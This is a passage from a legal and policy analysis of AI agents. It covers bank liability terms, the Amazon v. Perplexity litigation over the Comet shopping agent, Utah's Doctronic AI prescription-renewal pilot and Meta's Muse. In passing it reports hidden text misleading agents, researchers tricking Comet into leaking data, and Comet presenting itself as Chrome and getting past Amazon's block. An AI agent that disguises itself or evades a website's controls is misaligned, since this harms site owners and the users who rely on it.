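The bank's terms matter more when a criminal is involved. It is an open question who bears the loss when hidden text misleads an agent, and a clause covering manipulated inputs is meant to settle it in the bank's favour. Citibank goes further and makes customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* ("Citibank: customers responsible even if their AI agent is hacked"). For consumer accounts, that clause looks hard to enforce if a thief stole the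 customer's password from the agent's provider. Consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the customer had not given the thief the password.

Wells Fargo's clause applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation", so the bank may not be claiming more than the law allows. But a customer who reads that they are liable for everything may give up a valid claim to recover all but $50 of the loss. Business customers don't have this statutory protection, so the new terms apply to them almost in full.

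The banks have a reasonable case. They did not choose the agent, cannot test it and do not see its instructions. If they had to refund every purchase a customer called a misunderstanding, they would also refund people who had changed their minds, and other customers would eventually pay. An agent that logs in with a full password also gets much more access than one purchase needs. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, said that technology companies were handling people's money "like children with a new toy" and that AI developers should bear the losses. A New York enforcement attorney at the conference that PYMNTS covered also thought that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions.

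This is a good argument for making providers pay, but the new terms leave the loss with the customer, whose claim against the provider is limited by the provider's own liability cap. Banks are also better placed than customers to build some safeguards. A bank could offer a separate agent login with a $300 limit and ask for confirmation when a payment looks unusual. If it offered neither, its complaint that customers share full passwords would be less convincing. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 Act's liability limits with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. It proposes private rules binding banks, merchants and AI developers, and thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary.

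California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers also expect lawsuits. Individual customers may struggle to bring them. Wells Fargo's May agreement, for example, sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, so a customer would have to pursue a $600 loss alone. A state regulator can challenge the terms without a customer's claim.

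## Amazon against Perplexity: when the user permits the agent and the website does not

Wells Fargo and Citibank now treat an agent's transactions as the customer's own. Amazon took the opposite view in a lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. It argued that when an AI agent shops in a customer's account, the company that makes the agent is the one entering the account and needs Amazon's permission. In August 2026, a US appeals court sided with Perplexity on who was entering, but it left Amazon other ways to keep agents out.

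### What Comet did in customers' accounts

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer, much like Google Chrome, and has an optional agent that Perplexity calls the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained in the appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, that when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's computer then carries out that step. According to PPC Land's summary of Perplexity's appeal brief, Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's machines send no requests directly to Amazon.

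The dispute began before Comet. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025), Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached a deal. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent working inside customers' accounts while the browser identified itself as Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint as reported by PPC Land. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself.

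On 31 October Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet, identify its agent and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in the store. The last demand went furthest, because it would let Amazon refuse even an agent that identified itself. Kaba argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and could not add a product to a delivery already on its way. He also cited security researchers who had tricked Comet into handing over data. Perplexity called the threat "bullying", and Amazon sued in November, complaining of a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

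### Who enters, and whose permission counts

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian statute. Both are mainly criminal laws against hacking, but victims can also sue under them. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information as a result. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

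Perplexity says publicly that an agent has the same permissions as the user who sent it. If a customer may look through their own orders and buy detergent, so may software that the customer directs. In court, Perplexity also argued that it never entered Amazon's computers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the store's website. It also cited *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial judge found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers by copying data that Facebook had already sent to users.

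Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. Perplexity had written that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers chose the steps. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon argued that even if the traffic passed through a user's computer, the agent on Perplexity's system sent and received it.

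Amazon's best authority on permission was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures sent messages through people's Facebook accounts with their consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The same appeal court held Power Ventures liable. The judges compared the situation to someone borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box and bringing a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw that person out even if the friend gave permission to open the box.

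Amazon seems to have the better argument on permission. Amazon gives customers a conditional right to use their accounts, and they cannot give an agent more permission than they have themselves. But if breaking a website's conditions made access unauthorised, many people would be criminals. In *Van Buren* (2021), the US Supreme Court warned against attaching criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses this warning in connection with the Amazon case. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) adds that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools to collect information from websites.

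### The rulings

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She had indicated at the hearing that the case was close, but she found "strong evidence" that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Mondaq. The appeal court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

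On 4 August the appeal court overturned the injunction. The federal act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges reasoned that software is a tool and cannot be a "whoever". They concluded, on the evidence before them, that the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

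The rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour also supported this result. Besides, if Perplexity's access were a crime, the customers who asked it to shop might be accomplices, which Congress was unlikely to have intended. The claim under California's law failed for the same reason, even though that law may define access more broadly. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

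The judges did not think either precedent settled the matter. The *Power Ventures* court had assumed there was access without discussing it. *BrandTotal* concerned software that collected data passively, whereas the Assistant appears to do more. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had earlier called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the act to agents.

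Under the new ruling, much still depends on where the browser runs. OpenAI's Operator, which bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, ran its browser on OpenAI's machines, so the requests to the shop came from OpenAI. A court could therefore find that OpenAI had accessed the shop's computers, even though a shopper might not notice where the browser ran.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeal judges that was inconsistent with evidence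 from Perplexity's own servers. The judges had limited their decision to the facts before them, so new evidence about the servers could reopen the question of access.

| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Does Perplexity access Amazon's computers when Comet shops from a user's computer? | Probably not, on the evidence the appeal court saw |
| Would closer control by Perplexity change that? | Open |
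| Does the user's permission count if the website refuses? | Chesney thought it was not enough; the appeal court did not decide |
| Can Amazon restrict agents through its terms for customers? | The appeal court said its ruling does not prevent this |
| Can Perplexity be liable in negligence or another tort for what the Assistant does? | Expressly left open |

These rulings are only predictions about who would win at trial. The appeal court (third row) found that Perplexity had probably not entered at all, so it did not have to decide whose permission Perplexity needed. It therefore did not hold that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

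If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user also breaks Amazon's rules on agents. Amazon is unlikely to sue its own customers, but it could suspend their accounts. To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had agreed to the terms. Alternatively, Amazon could argue that Perplexity wrongly induced customers to break their contracts, which is a tort in California.

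English law looks less favourable to Perplexity. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit an offence by causing "a computer to perform any function" in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Instructions from Perplexity's servers fit those words more easily than they fit the American idea of entry. Only someone entitled to control access can consent to it, and for Amazon's store that is probably Amazon. But the act does not let victims sue, so Amazon would have to persuade a prosecutor or bring a different claim.

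### How an agent can identify itself

With every page request, a browser sends a short text called a user-agent string, which names the browser and its version. Perplexity could have added a word to Comet's string whenever the Assistant was active. Amazon could then have blocked the Assistant while still letting the same customer shop by hand in Comet.

Any software can copy another program's user-agent string, so the string does not prove which program sent a request. A website can also check the internet address a request comes from. This identifies agents that run on their provider's servers, but not Comet, whose requests come from users' homes.

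Digital signatures, which payment mandates also rely on, are harder to fake. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites. Signing is harder for a browser on a user's computer, because someone could extract a secret key that came with every copy. The provider's server could issue short-lived signatures instead, but the browser would then depend on that server.

For the $900 ticket, a signed request would let the airline record that a particular company's agent chose the fare and ticked the "no refunds" box. The user could cite that record against the provider, which could no longer suggest that the user had clicked the button. If many customers reported overspending, the airline could trace the problem to one product and block only that one. The signature would not show the $300 limit or prove that the user had agreed to the purchase; both would require a mandate.

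Identification also lets a website control much more precisely what it blocks. An airline could let agents compare fares but require a person to pay. It could also charge agents more, or admit only those whose makers had signed a deal with it. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to public pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), so even an agent that identified itself would not be allowed to order from a customer's account.

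An agent that identifies itself but has no right to enter a website is easy to block. This helps explain why Perplexity resisted identifying its agent, and perhaps why so few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed published stable identifiers. A legal duty for agents to identify themselves would therefore be fairer if the law also limited the reasons a dominant website could give for refusing them.

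### When a refusal protects a market position

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Chinese apps have also blocked a phone agent made by ByteDance.

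Amazon says that Meta's Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says that shared details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Amazon's complaints here concern customers' safety, and Meta could fix the problems or let an outsider check them. Constantin reports that Amazon also objects to agents bypassing its personalised pages. This is a weaker safety argument, because some customers use an agent to avoid Amazon's recommendations.

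Those pages also carry advertising, which earns Amazon more than $50 billion a year. Sponsored listings have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest detergent. Perplexity told the appeal court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' websites. In early 2026, some small shops complained that it had listed their products without their permission. A rule that agents need the seller's permission would also apply to Buy for Me.

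Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service, which ordered through Perplexity's own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because the buyer uses their own Amazon account.

Competition law generally lets companies choose whom to deal with, and refusing is a legal risk only for a company with great market power. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon has such power in online retail, which Amazon denies. But American courts rarely make even a monopolist deal with a rival.

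European law is stricter. In *Alphabet v Enel X* (2025), Google had refused to let an app for finding charging points work with Android Auto. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may break the law by refusing access to a platform it has opened to others. The company can justify a refusal if access would endanger the platform's security. Amazon could reply that it opened its store to shoppers and sellers, but never to other companies' software.

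The flight errand has a closer precedent. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Ryanair about €256 million for making it hard for travel agencies to sell its flights, partly by blocking their bookings on its website. Ryanair said it would appeal. The provider of an Italian AI agent blocked by an airline could make a similar complaint, but only if the airline was dominant. A small airline could refuse every agent, and its customers could easily fly with someone else.

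The companies that make agents may become powerful too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) from the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority. The authority studied the market on its own initiative, and its opinion is advisory and does not find that anyone broke the law. Agents could not yet complete purchases in France, but they did recommend products. The authority describes them as new entry points to the internet that are turning into platforms, where people use other companies' services without leaving the agent.

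The authority's tests show that an agent can influence which sellers a shopper finds. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, and that the authority thinks this explains why ChatGPT's answers drew on more English-language sources. A French shop could lose sales this way even if nobody decided to exclude it.

Forcing Amazon to admit every agent could therefore move power over shoppers from one large company to three others. But the authority also lists access to data and compatibility with other services among the barriers that keep agent developers from growing. Refusals by large websites would probably hurt small developers most, because a start-up, unlike OpenAI or Google, cannot offer a retailer millions of customers in return for access.

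It would be fairer to judge Amazon's motives by how it treats an agent that identifies itself, stores no passwords and passes an independent security check. If Amazon refused such an agent, its safety reasons would be hard to believe. When a customer authorises a service, the EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Amazon to give that service continuous access to the customer's marketplace data. An agent could use this access to read the customer's purchase history, but not to place an order.

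## Utah's automated prescription renewals: when software makes a medical decision

Comet needed permission from its users and, if Amazon is right, from Amazon too. Software that renews prescriptions also needs permission from the state, because American states let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines. Utah has an office that can suspend such rules for companies testing AI. That office signed a contract with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and the pilot went live in January 2026. In this pilot, Doctronic is the provider and the patient is the user.

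Doctronic justifies the pilot by arguing that renewals are routine but slow. Twenty-four of Utah's 29 counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to its proposal, and patients who wait too long for a renewal may stop taking their medicine. Doctors already often renew long-term prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

### What the state waived

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title, the state made four main concessions:

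- Doctronic's AI may authorise a renewal and send it to a pharmacist.
- Utah's licensing division will not pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence.
- The AI counts as meeting several telehealth rules if it follows the agreed steps, and it need not keep the medical records that those rules require.
- The division will not discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the doctor left to the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

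All other state and federal law still applies, and injured patients can sue. The state can extend the 12-month contract or end it early.

The contract lists 192 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes contraceptives and two widely used blood thinners, but excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and all injectable drugs. The AI cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

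Utah has since removed two drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They are flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a headache drug that can lead to dependence. Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch, so the removals suggest that they missed some risks.

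### One renewal, step by step

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service. Doctronic must disclose that the patient is dealing with AI and explain how to complain to the state.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose and checks the name against the patient's identity.
3. The software looks the prescription up in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
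4. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and lab tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.
6. The prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

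The contract reduces the doctors' part in three phases.

| Phase | Patients in the original contract | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, but afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah later made it harder to leave phase one. Doctronic now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines, so a good record on allergy pills no longer counts towards blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, it needs at least 2,250 in total. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the AI had not yet made a final decision to renew. The outlet also describes phase two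 as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the review in the contract.

### Doctors agreed with most renewals

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's own doctors, who reviewed the decisions, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals, based on the information the AI had gathered.

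Out of every 100 requests, the first doctor approved about 66 renewals, only the second doctor approved another four, and neither approved two. Of the 28 cases the AI referred to a person, the doctors thought 19 needed one and nine did not.

These figures are good evidence that the AI rarely recommends something a doctor would find absurd, but weaker evidence that it is safe. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the 91% figure, as it did to 97%, but could not lower it. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the cases the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they were checking a recommendation instead of deciding from scratch, which tends to make people agree.

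A bigger problem is that the doctors judged the renewals on information that the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell and the AI didn't ask the right question, the AI and the doctor could both wrongly approve the renewal. To detect that kind of error, someone has to compare the AI's notes with an independent examination or follow patients for months.

The early numbers are also too small to rule out rare harm. Suppose none of the first 250 patients is seriously harmed. If each patient's true risk is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So 250 patients without serious harm are compatible with a true rate of one in 100. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the same 5% chance would correspond to a risk of about 0.24%, or 240 people in every 100,000.

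The AI should be compared with ordinary renewals, which also go wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the agreement could reflect a habit among doctors of renewing too readily. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI or to their usual clinic, then counted hospital visits and missed doses, would provide much better evidence.

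Doctronic also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. The study covered new complaints rather than renewals, and the company's two founders are among its authors.

### Objections from doctors, pharmacists and security testers

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. They also complained that the state had told them about the pilot only after it had started.

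The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still approved every renewal and that the AI had to ask the same questions a doctor would. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what happens when doctors stop approving each renewal. The state said Doctronic would first have to prove consistent safety. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, also objected in June to renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

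*Drug Topics* (2026), a pharmacy trade magazine, pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's AI cannot. A doctor who renews the prescription without seeing the patient can't measure it either, but may have past readings in the patient's file. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should be required to have access to that file. The state later listed better use of health records among its changes to the pilot.

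Outside security testers found that people may be able to manipulate the system. In a status report about three months after launch, the state replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits block controlled substances (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). It had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The reply is reasonable for patients with honest requests, but someone who wants a drug they should not have is not a typical user. The best protection against such people is the drug list, which ordinary code can enforce.

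Doctronic has told its critics that it began cautiously. Its co-chief executive Matt Pavelle called the first drug list "very conservative" and hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs later. His colleague Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it overcautious. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic saves money when fewer cases go to doctors, so the state should decide when to loosen the system's settings.

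Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, warned of "scope creep", in which a company extends an accepted system without the same scrutiny as before. By October 2026 the state had extended its programme to first prescriptions for acne, but with added scrutiny (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Two doctors must approve each prescription at first, and they can switch to reviewing prescriptions afterwards only if the AI agrees with them at least 95% of the time. The new pilots could eventually provide medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

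### Who answers for a harmful renewal

Suppose a patient renews lisinopril a month after another clinic prescribed spironolactone. Together the two drugs can raise potassium to a dangerous level, so a careful doctor would want a recent blood test. The patient mistakes an old test for a recent one, the AI recommends renewal, and the patient ends up in hospital.

In phase one, this is a fairly ordinary malpractice claim, meaning a claim that a health professional was negligent. The patient has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have asked for the test result and that doing so would have prevented the harm. The doctor who approved the renewal can be liable, and so can Doctronic as the employer.

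In phase three a doctor's name is still on the prescription, but the doctor has probably never seen the case. American malpractice claims normally require a doctor-patient relationship, and this doctor could deny having one. The patient could answer that the pharmacy relied on the doctor's licence when it supplied the drug. If a court accepted that, the doctor would be close to what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

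The patient could also sue Doctronic for its own negligence, such as letting the AI accept a patient's memory in place of a lab report. It is unclear whether a court would compare the AI with a careful doctor or Doctronic with a careful software company. The first standard is better for patients because nobody would have to examine the code to see that the AI had skipped a test any doctor would want. Utah caps damages for pain and suffering in malpractice claims at $450,000, and a court would have to decide whether Doctronic counts as a health care provider that can use the cap.

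Mello considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Its section on Doctronic's obligations requires adequate "financial resources" but does not mention insurance. The state has since tried to clarify accountability by requiring companies in the programme to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and by barring them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms of use. These rules give a patient far more protection than PocketOS had against Cursor. However, self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay claims, and a start-up could fail before a claim reaches court.

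The state also tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". This seems to conflict with the contract, in which the licensing division agrees not to enforce rules on professional conduct against doctors who merely lend their names to AI renewals. A patient can still sue such a doctor, but the division would probably not act on a complaint.

### When American law treats software as a medical device

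Utah can waive only its own rules. Under federal law, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require evidence before a company sells it. This can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
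- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- The professional can check the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed its reading of these conditions. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a professional several options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense, provided it meets the other conditions. Under separate guidance, the agency does not apply the device rules to low-risk wellness products, such as sleep trackers, that make no claims about disease.

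The exemption for clinical software does not cover software that advises patients, because the exemption depends on a trained reader who can spot a bad recommendation. A doctor who reads "renew lisinopril" can ask about the patient's potassium, but most patients would not know to ask. The FDA chooses not to regulate some simple patient tools, such as medication reminders, because a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone.

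In phase one, Doctronic could argue that its AI only advises its doctors. That argument fails in the later phases, when a renewal takes effect before any doctor has considered it. The pharmacist is also a health professional, but checks the prescription and doesn't decide whether the patient needs it. Doctronic could still argue that its AI is not a product because it practises medicine, which the states regulate, but the AI can do so and still be a product.

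A second federal rule allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only if a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed them. This helps explain why Utah keeps a doctor's name on every renewal. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA cleared it.

For now the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That protects Doctronic from FDA action only while the agency's leaders hold that view, and an injured patient could still argue that Doctronic should have sought clearance.

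### Chatbots that only advise

If a general chatbot wrongly tells someone to keep taking lisinopril, the person still has to get the pills, and a doctor or pharmacist may catch the error. A renewal agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy without a separate decision by the patient or, in the later phases, by a doctor.

That does not make the chatbot safer overall. Doctronic's renewals cover fewer than 200 drugs, follow fixed steps and end with a pharmacist. The chatbot will discuss any drug at any dose with anyone, at any hour, and nobody checks what happens next.

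The law nevertheless regulates a general chatbot less strictly than Doctronic's software. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, and the developer of a general chatbot can say that it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Doctronic would struggle to make that claim because its software sends prescriptions to pharmacies.

Several states have passed laws to fill part of this gap. Since January 2026, California has banned AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care. It is unclear whether the ban covers "AI doctor", which uses a protected title but makes clear that no human is involved. Oregon bars AI from using nursing titles. Illinois goes further for mental health. Its 2025 law forbids AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions alone, with fines of up to $10,000. The Illinois law applies even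 if a chatbot is open about being an AI, which could be enough to comply with California's law.

Attorneys general have turned to broader claims. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the alleged harms include dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

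These suits focus on how OpenAI presented its product, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT practised medicine or is a medical device. That approach would be harder to use against Doctronic's renewals, because patients learn at the start that they are dealing with AI and the state publishes the limits.

### Whether Europe or Britain would allow it

In the EU, Doctronic would need approval for the software and a qualified person to issue the prescription. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software intended to guide treatment is a medical device. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Snitem* (2017), under the previous law, that software is a medical device if it checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses. EU law has no general exemption for software whose recommendations a doctor can check.

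Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death. A drug list that includes blood thinners would probably put the software in a higher class. Devices that need independent assessment generally also count as high-risk under the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the regulation, including its rules for software.

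Certification would not let the AI prescribe, because EU law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and each country decides which professions qualify. Phase one could be lawful with certified software, because a doctor makes each decision. Phase three would be unlawful unless a country treated a doctor's general instructions to the AI as a prescription for every patient the AI later approved.

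A company can test an uncertified device in the EU by running a clinical investigation, which requires ethical review, informed consent and a system for compensating injured participants, usually insurance. Patients in Utah's pilot also give consent, but the contract does not require an ethics committee or a comparison group.

Great Britain's medical device rules derive from an older EU law and put much decision-support software in the lowest class, which manufacturers certify themselves, though the government plans to tighten these rules. The prescribing rules are a bigger obstacle to automated renewals. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 require a prescription signed by an "appropriate practitioner", such as a doctor or a specially qualified nurse or pharmacist. Software does not qualify, and no British regulator has a general power like Utah's to waive the requirement for one company.

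| Arrangement | Utah | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends, a doctor approves each renewal | Allowed in the pilot | Allowed with certified software | Allowed if the software meets the device rules |
| AI renews, doctors check a sample later | Allowed once the state approves; federal position unsettled | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |

British doctors can already avoid repeated paperwork through the NHS's repeat dispensing scheme, which lets them authorise up to a year's supply in advance. A pharmacy hands it out in instalments after asking whether anything has changed. This saves doctors much of the time that automated renewal would, but it does not help a patient whose authorisation has run out and who cannot get an appointment. A British company could use AI to prepare that patient's review for a doctor. Under the pharmacy regulator's 2025 guidance,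 prescribers should not rely on an online questionnaire alone for high-risk medicines, and a conversation with an AI may be little better if nobody verifies the answers.

### What the World Health Organization recommends

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle text, images and other data. It covers five uses in health: diagnosis and care, patients' own use, paperwork, medical training, and research. Doctronic's pilot combines the first three.

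The WHO warns that these models can give false or incomplete answers and that doctors and patients may trust them too much. It mainly advises governments to have a regulator assess and approve models for use in health care, and to require independent audits after release. It says the audits should be public and should show results separately for groups such as older or disabled people. It also recommends that developers build models for well-defined tasks and involve patients and health workers from the start.

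Utah's pilot does well on the narrow task and on publication, since anyone can read the contract and the summary results. It does less well on independence, because Doctronic's own doctors produced the first results, the outside evaluation began only after the launch, and the medical board was not involved at the start. The published summary does not break down results by age or language, although the state mentions multilingual support as a benefit.

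The WHO also wants people harmed by these models to have a realistic way to get compensation. It suggests that governments consider rules that make it easier to prove what caused an injury, or no-fault funds that pay without a finding of negligence. Such a fund would help the patient with the dangerous potassium level, who would otherwise have to prove whether the AI, the doctor or their own mistaken memory was to blame. Utah has not set one up for its pilots.

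## Meta's Muse in Britain: consumer, data protection and financial rules for a personal agent

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026. It needed no permission comparable to the contract that Doctronic needed with the state of Utah before its software could renew prescriptions. Britain has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators. In a letter from the science and business departments (DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*), ministers asked 19 of these regulators to publish plans for safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year.

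Four regulators share most of the responsibility for Muse. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees financial services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety law, which matters here mainly if an agent counts as a search engine.

### What Muse does and when it asks

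Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". By 9 November it had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) reports that it was the first AI agent launched in Britain by a Big Tech company.

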